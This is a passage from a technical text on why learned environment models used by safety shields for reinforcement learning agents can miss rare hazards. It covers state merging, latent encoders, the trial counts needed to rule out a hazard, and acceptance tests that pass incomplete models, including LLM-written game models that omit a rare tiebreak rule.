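Automata learning can lose a hazard when it merges nodes in the tree of recorded histories. Without merging, the model could make no predictions for unrecorded histories. But von Berg and Aichernig (2025) explain in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* that one merge can force others. If both nodes have a branch for the same action and outcome, the learner must also merge the nodes at the ends of those branches, and so on down the tree.

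In IOALERGIA, two nodes must have the same label, and for every action they must lead to each outcome about equally often. The nodes that follow them must pass the same test. To decide what "about equally often" means, the algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to stray from the true one. Suppose the agent took the action $n_1$ times in one node and $n_2$ times in the other, and a given outcome followed $f_1$ and $f_2$ times. In its usual form, the test allows the merger if

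$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right|<\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a significance level that the user chooses. Mao and colleagues summarise the principle as "two nodes are compatible, if there is no evidence against that".

Suppose the agent took an action 1,000 times in each of two nodes, with three accidents in one and none in the other. At $\alpha=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.086, and the observed difference is 0.003. If the other outcomes also pass the test, the learner merges the nodes, and the merged state has three accidents in 2,000 tries. The estimated risk at the dangerous node falls from 0.003 to 0.0015. A probabilistic shield with a limit of 0.002 would have blocked the action there before the merge, but now permits it.

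The table shows how many accidents the test tolerates in one node when the other has had none.

| Tries in each node | Largest tolerated difference | Most accidents in one node that still allow a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | more than 1 | 7 (every try) |
| 100 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 271 |
| 100,000 | 0.0086 | 858 |

To detect a difference of 0.003, the test needs about 820,000 tries in each node. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem, because even at $\alpha = 1$, the highest value allowed, the test tolerates a difference of 0.037 with 1,000 tries in each node.

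With only three accidents, no test could do much better, because all three would happen at the same place one time in four even if both places were equally dangerous. But the Hoeffding test would still allow the merger if there had been 20 accidents at one place and none at the other, a split that would happen by chance about one time in 500,000.

*PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) proves that the probability of wrongly keeping two equivalent states apart stays below $2\alpha$. The probability of wrongly merging two different states depends on the amount of data, and the test's significance level doesn't limit it. For a shield, a wrong merge is usually the more dangerous mistake.

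The dilution can be much worse than a factor of two. If the safe place has 100,000 tries and the dangerous one still has three accidents in 1,000 tries, the merged estimate is about 0.00003, a hundredth of the true risk. More data from the safe place would never separate them, because the 1,000 tries at the dangerous place alone keep the tolerance above 0.043.

The counts in the test are also lower than the total number of visits to a place. Mao and colleagues run every test on the original tree, where each node stands for one exact history, so visits by different routes don't add up. Imagine an agent that chooses at random among four moves for 30,000 episodes, which is how long the agents of Tappler and colleagues trained. After five moves there are 1,024 possible sequences, each with about 29 visits, and the agent has tried each possible next move only about seven times. With seven tries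 on both sides, no difference is large enough to prevent a merger. Even if the other node had unlimited data, the tolerance would be 0.51, so a move that caused three falls in seven tries would pass as equivalent to one that never caused any. (A real agent repeats its favourite moves, so some branches have far more data than this and others have less.)

Requiring a minimum number of observations gives some protection. *Stochastic Directly-Follows Process Discovery Using Grammatical Inference* (2023) describes such a threshold in ALERGIA, the algorithm from which IOALERGIA derives. Not all other tests aim to merge less. *FlexFringe* (2022) describes an automata-learning tool with a likelihood-ratio test that judges a whole merger at once. The test is meant to avoid the needlessly large models that result when ALERGIA tests each pair of nodes separately.

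Learned models can be too large as well as too small. On the smallest grids with walls, Tappler and colleagues learned models with slightly more states than the grid had tiles. Without coordinates, several tiles look the same, so the learner needs extra states to tell them apart by their histories.

Merging is less of a threat for a yes/no shield, because the merged state keeps the outgoing transitions of both nodes. The shield treats an accident recorded at one node as possible at the other, which may block a safe action but doesn't hide the accident.

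### Cells and encoders that hide a distinction

A grid over a continuous state space groups states by position, regardless of what happens in them. The 2023 shield by Brorholt and colleagues simulates each action from a sample of points in every cell, so it can miss a hazard that lies between those points. For example, a cell 1 metre square might contain a slippery patch of 20 by 20 centimetres. A regular pattern of 16 points, 25 centimetres apart, can miss the patch, and repeating the simulation from the same points will then miss it every time. Sixteen random points miss it about 52% of the time. If the patch causes a fall on only 1% of crossings, one simulation from each random point will miss the fall more than 99% of the time. Denser sampling soon requires many simulations, since four points per dimension means 16 per cell in two dimensions but 256 in four.

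In a neural world model, the encoder groups situations by computing a latent vector for each one, and a latent safety filter can't distinguish two situations with the same vector. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder trained to predict the next latent vector can succeed while discarding every unstable mode of the system. An unstable mode is a kind of motion in which a small deviation grows by itself, as when a tall stack starts to tip. In the extreme case, an encoder that produced the same vector for every image would make the next vector trivial to predict. Designers can rule out that case, but good prediction alone doesn't ensure that the vector contains the information that matters for safety.

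Sometimes the camera barely shows the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that had to avoid spilling from an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice. They recorded 650 pouring and tilting motions, half of them with an empty bottle, and trained one world model on camera images and another on images plus readings from a touch sensor. They then switched the filter off, let the robot spill rice from a full bottle in 50 trials, and checked each model's predictions. The camera model had put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one, while the model with touch had done so for only one sequence.

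A full bottle looks the same as an empty one on camera until rice comes out. Even a perfectly fitted camera model can therefore predict only the average risk for the two, weighted by how often each appeared in the training data. Merging states dilutes risk in the same way. If one bottle in 20 had been full during training, the model would predict a 5% risk for a tilt that always spills rice from a full bottle.

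The researchers then lowered the risk threshold. They used the 50 recorded spills to choose a value that should let through about 12% of spills, which was 0.02 for the camera model. In new trials, both filters allowed a spill from a full bottle in 14% of runs. But with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera filter permitted only 18% of pours, compared with 60% for the filter with touch. The lower threshold made up for the camera filter's missing information by also blocking most harmless pours.

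In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With camera and infrared images, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. The camera filter often intervened early, but its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate, so this was not simply a case of unsafe permission. In one example, the camera model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

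A simple classifier for detecting overheating from the encoded camera images was right 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%. Guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers estimated that the camera images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for infrared.

Training with a better sensor can help even if the robot later lacks it. Kim and colleagues trained another model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though it intervened at widely varying temperatures, usually too early. The model was much better at predicting how the robot's actions would affect safety, even though the encoded images contained no more information about the current temperature than before.

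Designers can also use safety labels to decide what the encoder keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares a classifier added to a finished world model, a world model also trained on the labels, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the system reach the most goals. These results measure needless caution rather than missed hazards. The labels can also only teach an encoder to recognise failures that somebody has recorded.

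## How many observations are needed to rule out a hazard

Even if data collection, model fitting and abstraction all go right, the records may be too short to contain the hazard. The delivery robot's operators recorded 40 crossings, but they would have needed 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

To get such a number, suppose that an action leads to a hazardous successor with probability $p$, and that the operators try it $n$ times. Assume for now that conditions never change and that no outcome affects another. Each trial goes well with probability $1-p$, so the probability that they all do is

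$$(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$$

If the operators accept a probability of at most $\delta$ of missing the hazard, $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ trials are enough. With $\delta=0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)\approx 3$, so they need about $3/p$ trials. They should expect about three accidents in that many trials, unless they stop at the first one.

### What a clean record shows

The same formula also works backwards. After $n$ trials without an accident, solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives the risk at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

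$$p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small medical trials, where often no patient has the side effect being studied. For the van at the icy junction, 500 trips without a crash give an upper limit of about 0.6%, six times the permitted 0.1%. A shield that used this limit instead of the estimated risk of zero would have blocked the short route. The limit falls to 0.1% only after 2,995 trips without a crash. Since the real risk is 0.2%, the chance of that many crash-free trips in a row is about one in 400.

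The 95% describes the method's reliability over repeated use. If an action's hazard has probability $p$ or more, at most 5% of records of $3/p$ trials will be clean. The probability that a particular action is hazardous also depends on how probable the hazard was before the data. Someone who starts at 50% for a hazard of probability $p$ should lower that to about 5% after $3/p$ clean trials, but someone who starts at 90% should lower it only to 31%. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a starting probability for Markov decision processes in general.

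The rule of three can also make an action look far more dangerous than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where regulators recommend it for estimating how common a side effect is when no trial participant had it. The estimate can be higher than the true frequency. A shield has the same problem with actions that the agent has rarely tried. After 20 trials without an accident, the upper limit on an action's risk is 14%, even if the action is perfectly safe. More trials help, but an action whose true risk is half the permitted limit has only a 22% chance of completing the required number without an accident.

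The table gives the number of trials for a range of probabilities. The last two columns are for a model with 1,000 state-action pairs.

| Probability of the hazard | Trials for one pair, 95% | Trials for one pair, 99% | Trials per pair for 1,000 pairs, jointly 95% | Total for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 299 | 459 | 986 | 986,000 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,899 | 9.9 million |
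| $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 99,030 | 99 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 990,344 | 990 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 9,903,483 | 9.9 billion |

These figures come from the exact binomial calculation. Many algorithms instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which is much weaker for rare events. After $n$ clean trials it gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, so lowering the limit to $10^{-4}$ takes 150 million trials, compared with 30,000 in the table. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend two better intervals. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the narrower of the two for probabilities near 0 or 1, and it extends the exact calculation to records that contain some accidents.

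### Many state-action pairs

With 30,000 trials, a hazard of probability $10^{-4}$ has a 5% chance of going unrecorded. If a model has 1,000 state-action pairs and each has such a hazard, about 50 will be missing from the records. To bring the chance of missing any of them down to 5%, the usual tool is the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Each pair may then have a miss probability of only $0.05/1{,}000$, which requires

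$$\frac{\ln(20{,}000)}{10^{-4}}\approx 99{,}000$$

trials per pair, or 99 million in all. The stricter confidence level only multiplies the work per pair by 3.3. Most of the cost arises because each of the 1,000 pairs needs its own trials.

The union bound adds few unnecessary trials here. If the trials at different pairs are independent, the miss probabilities can be combined exactly, as Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest, but this reduces the 99,000 trials by only about 250. Knowing that at most one pair in the model is hazardous would reduce the number much further. Then 30,000 trials per pair would detect a hazardous pair with 95% probability, even if nobody knew which pair it was.

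With further techniques, Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in their experiments. Some of this reduction comes from skipping state-action pairs whose exact probabilities don't affect the answer. For example, if an agent can stay within a group of states forever and get from any of them to any other, its best chance of eventually reaching a goal is the same from all of them, so the probabilities of moves within the group don't matter. But to identify such a group, the algorithm must already know every state that each action in it can lead to, so this shortcut cannot help find a missing transition.

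### Dangerous states that the agent seldom reaches

The table gives the number of times the agent must try the action. If the agent reaches the dangerous state in a fraction $r$ of episodes and tries the action once each time, the hazard occurs with probability $rp$ per episode, so the operators need about $3/(rp)$ episodes. If 1% of the van's trips cross the expressway bridge, and a crossing ends in a crash with probability 0.002, the operators need about 150,000 trips.

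The fraction $r$ can be tiny if the agent explores at random. Suppose it has four possible moves at each step, and only one sequence of ten moves leads to a pit. The agent makes that sequence about once in a million episodes ($4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$), so the operators need about three million episodes to record a fall, even though the sequence always ends in one. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a related result for game models that language models write as code. One part of such a model works out which hidden positions fit a player's observations. The number of random games the paper's bound requires to check this part grows exponentially with the number of moves. *Improving Trust Estimates in Planning Domains with Rare Failure Events* (Potts, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2013) mentions failures so rare that a planner might need $10^{12}$ simulated runs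 for one to occur.

An upper limit on the risk per episode holds only if the agent behaves as it did during recording. Aguilar Martín shows that if a model makes no mistakes in $N$ randomly played games, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability of meeting an error in another random game is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/N$. A trained agent may visit the affected states much more often. If random exploration reaches a slippery strip in 1% of episodes and the trained agent crosses it in every episode, the risk per episode can be 100 times the calculated limit.

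### Long exposure

Suppose a fleet of robots will cross a strip of floor a million times, and the operators allow a 1% chance of any fall in that whole period. The risk per crossing must then be at most about $10^{-8}$, and it takes about 300 million clean crossings to show this with 95% confidence. In general, for a risk budget $B$ over $H$ steps the requirement is

$$n\approx\frac{3H}{B}$$

With a 1% budget, the test needs 300 times as many crossings without a fall as the promise covers. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each making 100 crossings a day, would need ten days for the million crossings and over eight years for the test. One fall during the test would raise the requirement to about 474 million crossings.

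A larger risk per step may be acceptable if the agent rarely takes the action. The acceptable risk depends on the expected number of uses over the whole period, which operators often can't know in advance.

### Why no other analysis of the data does much better

A better method would not remove the requirement of $3/p$ trials. Comparing two environments shows why. In the safe one, the action never leads to the hazard. In the hazardous one, it leads there with probability $p$ and otherwise behaves exactly as in the safe one.

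The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event. For the records of $n$ trials in these two environments, it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The distance is at least $1-(1-p)^n$ because the record contains the hazard with probability 0 in the safe environment and $1-(1-p)^n$ in the hazardous one. It cannot be larger because the hazardous environment produces a clean record with probability $(1-p)^n$, and clean records have the same distribution in both environments. The two distributions can therefore differ only in the remaining probability, $1-(1-p)^n$.

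Now take any rule that reads the record and decides whether to permit the action. If it permits the action in the safe environment with probability at least $1-\delta$, its probability of doing so in the hazardous one can be lower by no more than the distance, so

$$P_{\text{hazardous}}(\text{permit})\ge (1-\delta)-\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]=(1-p)^n-\delta$$

With 1,000 trials, $p=10^{-4}$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.85. A shield that correctly permits the safe action 95% of the time will therefore permit the hazardous one at least 85% of the time. This is true whether the shield counts outcomes, computes intervals or uses a neural network, and even if the agent chooses when to try the action, as long as it does so at most $n$ times.

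The bound can be tightened slightly. Clean records look the same in both environments, so a rule permits the action after a clean record equally often in both. The probability of a wrong permission is therefore at least $(1-\delta)(1-p)^n$. A rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time in either environment needs at least about $2.94/p$ trials. The rule of three needs $3/p$, so no rule can meet this limit with many fewer trials.

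However many trials the operators record, the bound approaches $1-\delta$ as $p$ approaches zero. A finite sample therefore cannot prove that a transition is absent. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a die that shows the same face a million times in a row. The die could still be fair, although such a run is extremely unlikely.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* of how much one unseen transition can matter. A system either reaches a target state directly or enters a loop between two other states, so its chance of ever reaching the target appears to be 50%. If the loop has an exit to the target, the chance is 100%, however improbable the exit is at each step, because the system has unlimited opportunities to take it. If the target were a crash, a model missing that exit would estimate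 the risk at half its true value.

Inspecting every item can rule out a hazard that a sample might miss. If one tile in a floor of 10,000 is loose and gives way whenever a robot crosses it, testing 9,500 random tiles finds it with 95% probability, and testing all of them finds it for certain. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys. Zero burglaries reported by 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence that there were none than zero reported by 10%. But complete inspection rules out a hazard only if the list of items is finite and each item always behaves the same way. If the loose tile gives way only once in 10,000 crossings, a test of every tile can still miss it.

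### Assuming a least transition probability

The two-environment argument relies on hazards of arbitrarily small probability. Many methods exclude them by assuming a least transition probability $p_{\min}$, so that every transition either has at least this probability or cannot occur. A transition that exists then escapes $n$ trials with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, derive the number of trials from this:

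$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, 299 clean trials are needed, the same number as in the table. Under the assumption, they show that the hazard probably doesn't exist, rather than only that its risk is probably below 1%.

Another version uses confidence intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe it, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply it to shields. The algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability of each successor seen so far, and stops when these bounds add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$. The remaining probability is then less than $p_{\min}$, which is too little for another successor. If all $n$ trials led to the same successor, the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is $0.025^{1/n}$. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, this exceeds 0.99 after 368 trials, rather than 299, because a two-sided interval assigns only half of the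 5% error probability to its lower end. A two-sided Hoeffding interval would require over 18,000 trials.

Meggendorfer and colleagues print the threshold as $p_{\min}$ instead of $1-p_{\min}$, evidently a slip. Code that used the printed threshold would stop after a single trial in this example, because the lower bound after one trial is 0.025, which exceeds 0.01.

This stopping rule becomes slow if an action has several common outcomes, because each lower bound falls short of the true probability and the shortfalls add up. With two equally likely successors and the 5% split between them, it takes about 50,000 trials for the bounds to sum to 0.99. Bounding the chance of a missing successor directly requires far fewer trials. If every successor has a probability of at least 0.01, there are at most 100 of them, and each goes unobserved in $n$ trials with probability at most $0.99^n$. By the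 union bound, the chance that any successor is missing is at most $100\times0.99^n$, which falls below 5% after 757 trials. The intervals are still useful for estimating the probabilities, but they are an inefficient way to check whether the list of successors is complete.

In Daca and colleagues' example, with $p_{\min}=0.01$, seeing each of the loop's two states about 500 times without an exit gives more than 99% confidence that no exit exists. Earlier methods used $p_{\min}$ and the number of states to fix the amount of simulation in advance, and that amount grew exponentially with the size of the system.

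Knowing how many successors each action has helps much more than knowing $p_{\min}$. If an action has three successors and the records contain only two, the count reveals that one is missing. Ashok and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge on 16 problems, with 30 minutes for each. Their algorithm returns an interval for the probability of reaching a target. With the successor counts, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16 problems. With only $p_{\min}$, it was that narrow on six, and on five others it still ran from 0 to 1.

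### Where the least probability could come from

If the assumed $p_{\min}$ is too high, the method can rule out a real hazard. Suppose the van's operators assume $p_{\min}=0.01$, but ice causes a crash on 0.2% of trips. There is a 48% chance of seeing no such crash in 368 trips, in which case the stopping rule removes the crash from the model at a stated confidence of 95%.

Daca and colleagues consider $p_{\min}$ a light assumption in many realistic settings. One of their examples is chemical reactions, for which limits on the reaction rates are typically known. The other is systems described in the language of PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, where one can read the smallest probability from the description without building the whole state space. In both cases, somebody already knows a good deal about how the system works, as with a board game that uses dice or a simulator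 whose code is available. A manufacturer's failure rate might provide a probability for one known fault, but not for faults that nobody has listed.

The records are not enough to determine $p_{\min}$. The smallest frequency in them describes only transitions that have occurred, and by the two-environment argument, a clean record is always compatible with a rarer transition. Physical environments may have no useful minimum. If gusts of wind push a drone sideways by a normally distributed distance, a push of six standard deviations to the left has a probability of about one in a billion, and larger pushes are less likely but still possible.

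The least transition probability also depends on the abstraction. If designers halve the width of the cells in a two-dimensional grid, each old cell becomes four new ones, and the probability of landing in it is divided among them. The least probability falls, often by a factor of four or more, although the environment has not changed.

Operators could instead treat $p_{\min}$ as the largest probability they are willing to ignore. They must then set it low enough for the number of steps the system will run. A hazard with probability $10^{-4}$ per step has a 63% chance of causing an accident over 10,000 steps, and several such hazards raise that chance.

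### Estimating the probability of something new

Another approach is to estimate how much probability belongs to outcomes that have not yet occurred, without assuming anything about each of them. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed such an estimate while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. If $N_1$ is the number of different outcomes that have occurred exactly once in $n$ trials, the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability mass is

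$$\hat M=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose five kinds of outcome occur exactly once in a van's log of 10,000 trips through a junction. The estimated probability that the next trip will bring a new kind of outcome is $5/10{,}000$, or 0.05%. This is because a trip removed at random from the log has an outcome new to the remaining trips only if that outcome occurred exactly once. The probability of this is $N_1/n$, where $N_1$ is the number of kinds of outcome that occurred once and $n$ is the number of trips.

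The estimate is accurate on average. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected values of $\hat M$ and of the true unseen mass $M$ differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat M]-\mathbb{E}[M]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}-\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n=\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The last sum is the expected total probability of the outcomes seen exactly once, divided by $n$, so it lies between 0 and $1/n$. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average.

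This method doesn't help much for a single action with few outcomes. After 500 safe trips on the short route, no outcome has occurred exactly once, so the method's estimate is zero, as is the estimated crash risk. The method works better when there are many rare outcomes, because those that have occurred exactly once indicate how many others have yet to occur.

Even an accurate estimate gives only the probability of something new, not the harm it would do. If the unseen 0.05% is all crashes, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 trips is 39%. It could instead be unusual but harmless traffic. Any unseen probability, however small, is a problem for a yes/no shield.

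Pooling many states into one estimate hides where the unseen transitions are. Suppose a log of a million transitions gives an estimate of 0.1% for the probability of an unseen transition, and 0.1% of the logged transitions start on the expressway bridge. All of that probability could belong to the bridge, where the agent has little experience, while the model is complete everywhere else. A separate estimate for each state would avoid this, but the estimate for the bridge would be based on only 1,000 transitions. The result also depends on how finely the log distinguishes outcomes. If every camera image counts as a separate outcome, each outcome occurs once and the estimate is 100%.

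### Dependent trials and changing conditions

In a true Markov decision process, repeated trials of an action in the same state are independent, so Daca and colleagues can count several visits to a state within one run as separate trials. But if the model's states leave out a condition that persists, such as ice or a wet floor, trials close together in time share that condition and are not independent.

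Suppose ice forms on the van's short route on one day in 500, stays all day and makes every van crash. The average risk is still 0.002 per trip. The operators record 500 trips a day for 20 days, and none of the 10,000 trips ends in a crash. If the trips were independent, the chance of missing the ice would be about two in a billion. But ice affects every trip on the same day, so the chance depends on the 20 days sampled and is $0.998^{20}$, or 96%. For a 95% chance of recording the ice, the operators need 1,497 days, or more than four years, no matter how many trips they make each day. Even this assumes that icy days are scattered at random through the year.

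Simulations can have the same fault. Ten thousand runs with different steering but the same simulated weather give only one observation of the weather.

Changing conditions also make old records less useful. After 30,000 summer trips without a crash, the upper limit on the average risk in summer is 0.01%. If winter makes a crash ten times as likely, the limit for winter is 0.1%, but the operators have to get the factor of ten from another source. If they can't say how conditions have changed, they may use only recent data. With a window of one month and 10,000 trips a month, the upper limit never falls below 0.03%, however many years the vans drive without a crash.

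## Why acceptance tests pass a model that omits a hazard

Operators who can't run enough trials to rule out a hazard may still hope that some check will expose the incomplete model before the shield goes into use. The seemingly most rigorous check is formal verification with a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely an event is in a given model. Operators could use one to confirm that the shielded agent stays within its risk limit, but this usually repeats a calculation the shield's designers have already done. Tappler and colleagues, for example, compute the safety value of every state and action on the learned model and build the shield from these values. For the van at the icy junction, a model checker would correctly calculate that the crash probability in the model is zero, because the model doesn't include ice.

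With a yes/no shield, an acceptance test run on the shield's own model can fail only if the software has a bug, because the shield already enforces the condition being tested. The test is still worth running because it can catch bugs and, with a probabilistic shield, reveal small permitted risks that add up over a long run. But it can't find a transition missing from the model, however often the operators repeat it. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* runs a model checker during operation, on a small model of the next few steps after each action. If that model omitted ice, the shield would approve an icy route every time.

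The usual check in machine learning is to fit the model to some of the records and test how well it predicts the rest. Suppose the operators fit the van's model to 400 of their 500 trips on the short route and test it on the other 100. The first 400 trips contain no crash 45% of the time. The test can reveal the omission only if the other 100 do contain one, and the chance that the first 400 have no crash and the other 100 have at least one is 8%. In the other 37% of cases, neither group contains a crash, and the model passes with the ice missing. This is the probability that all 500 trips went well, so dividing the records differently would not change it. If the operators recorded only on days without ice, the test trips are free of ice too and the model always passes.

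### How an average hides a rare error

Even if the test trips include a crash, the score may hardly change. A model that omits ice correctly predicts the outcome of 99.8% of trips on the short route. If these trips make up one in 1,000 of the recorded steps and the model is right everywhere else, its overall accuracy is 99.9998%.

Measures that compare whole distributions have the same weakness. In their 2026 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues tracked the average total variation distance between the true model and the estimate, which they could calculate because they knew the true model. They used the average to see whether the estimate improves as the agent explores, and it is fine for that, but it would make a poor acceptance test. Suppose a model has 1,000 state-action pairs and, at one of them, omits the delivery robot's 2% chance of falling into the pit. The distance at that pair is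 0.02, so the omission adds 0.00002 to the average. At a pair with two equally likely successors, chance alone produces an expected distance of about 0.013 after 1,000 trials. If the other pairs are like this, chance adds about 600 times as much to the average as the missing pit does.

Brorholt and colleagues also counted how often the shield found an action that met its risk threshold and how often it had to fall back on the least risky action. They knew which transitions were possible, so none could be missing from their model. If a model lacked a hazard, more actions would meet the threshold, and these counts would make the model look better than it is.

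A test can avoid averages by rejecting a model after a single wrong prediction. This works best in deterministic environments, where every prediction is either right or wrong.

### A tiebreak rule that random games seldom reach

Aguilar Martín studied this stricter kind of test on games. A large language model (LLM) reads a game's rules and some sample games made up of random legal moves, then writes a program that computes the result of each move. The sample games also serve as the acceptance test. If the program gets any transition wrong, the LLM receives an error report and revises the program, up to five times. Once the program reproduces every transition, a planner uses it to choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations inside the program and concentrates on the moves that lead to wins.

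On small games with complete rules, no program that passed the test was noticeably wrong in the positions that the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared one program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

The test will miss a rule that matters only if the rule comes up rarely in random games and often in competent ones, and such rules proved hard to find. In Connect Four, every rule that strongly affected a planner also decided at least 12% of random games, so a test of 40 random games would miss such a rule less than 1% of the time. A better candidate was a chess-like game on a 5×5 board, where a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Random games tend to end early, but careful players can manoeuvre for a long time. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals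 survive 100 turns. Without the tiebreak, such a game is a draw.

The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). According to the paper, it decides about half of the games between competent planners. That seems too high, because only 43% and 28% of such games lasted 100 turns in two of the paper's own measurements.

The LLM then wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak, using about 40 sample games for each. In ten cases the tiebreak had decided none of the sample games, and nine of these ten programs passed the test with 100% accuracy. In the other ten cases it had decided at least one game, and none of the programs passed. The nine programs that passed scored 34.5% against a planner with the true rules (counting a draw as half a win), while that planner scored 49.9% against a copy of itself. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and scored 47.1%.

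Since the LLM's programs might have had other faults, Aguilar Martín also wrote a model by hand that differed from the true game only in lacking the tiebreak. It scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, against 49.5% for the true rules, a difference of 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). Yet the tiebreak mattered in less than 1% of the positions the planner visited, and the model's accuracy on the visited positions was above 98%. A test that required 98% accuracy on positions from the planner's own games would also have passed this model.

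### The danger law

Aguilar Martín combines the two parts of the problem in a formula called the danger law:

$$\text{danger}=\kappa\,(1-r)^N$$

Here $r$ is the probability that a random game triggers the omitted rule, $N$ is the number of games in the test, and $\kappa$ is the average loss from using a model without the rule. With $\kappa=0.091$, $r=0.0253$ and $N=40$, the expected loss is about 3.3 percentage points. Changing the turn limit makes the tiebreak more or less common in random play, and the chance that the test misses it changes quickly:

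| Turn limit | Random games that the tiebreak decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Chance that 80 games miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.8% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 60 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 13% |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 40% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 59% |

The factor $(1-r)^N$ is proved by the same calculation as for a run of trials without an accident, and it is exact if the games are independent. The factor $\kappa$ is measured, and the law assumes that it stays constant when the turn limit changes. Some evidence supports this assumption. As the limit rose from 30 to 100 turns, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, but the share of games between planners that did so stayed roughly level, at 18% to 28%. With only 120 games per setting, however, a moderate trend could have gone unnoticed.

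$\kappa$ also has a proven upper bound. Suppose two planners, one with the true model and one with the faulty model, use the same random numbers. They make identical moves until one of them queries its model about a position where the two models differ. The loss therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one such query occurs in a game.

The law covers only faulty models that pass because the sample never triggers the rule. A rule can also appear in the sample without the LLM learning it. In a further 120 runs, the LLM received fresh games at each revision, and all 120 programs still lacked the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín then found that the error reports had never shown the LLM the expected results. With corrected reports, 12 of 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak. More sample games made the test more likely to reject a faulty program, but they didn't lead the LLM to write a correct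 one. Stating the tiebreak in a sentence in the rules was enough for the LLM to write a correct program.

### A game lost every time after a perfect test

A second game, Beacon, is an extreme case of the problem. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. In each of the first eight rounds, a player has only one safe move, which depends on their own type, and any other move loses immediately. In a final round, each player guesses the other's type, which is easy because the opponent's earlier moves reveal it.

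A player who moves at random survives eight rounds with probability $1/2^8$, so two random players both reach the final round about once in 65,536 games. Competent players always reach it. Aguilar Martín wrote a model with one deliberate error, which reverses the opponent's inferred type in the final round only. This error is in inferring a hidden fact, whereas the tiebreak error is in a transition. An acceptance test with 2,000 random games made 8,156 comparisons and found no mismatch. The planner with this model lost all 1,200 games, while two planners with correct models always drew.

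Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner fixed the test, which then found four mismatches in 8,190 comparisons and rejected the model. The planner's game was certain to reach the final round, where the error was certain to appear. The planner used the true rules, so errors in the model could not keep it away from the states where the model was wrong. The true rules are available for a game, but operators who have to learn their model from data have no equivalent. They may be able to obtain a competent agent's transitions only by letting the agent act in the real environment.

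### A planner stuck at a wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) extends the work from games to simulated physical systems. In the first, a cart moves along a line. It can collect a small reward on the left or a larger one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the larger one. The faulty model leaves out the wall and is exact everywhere else. At each step, the planner simulates a set of action sequences on the model and carries out the first action of the best one.

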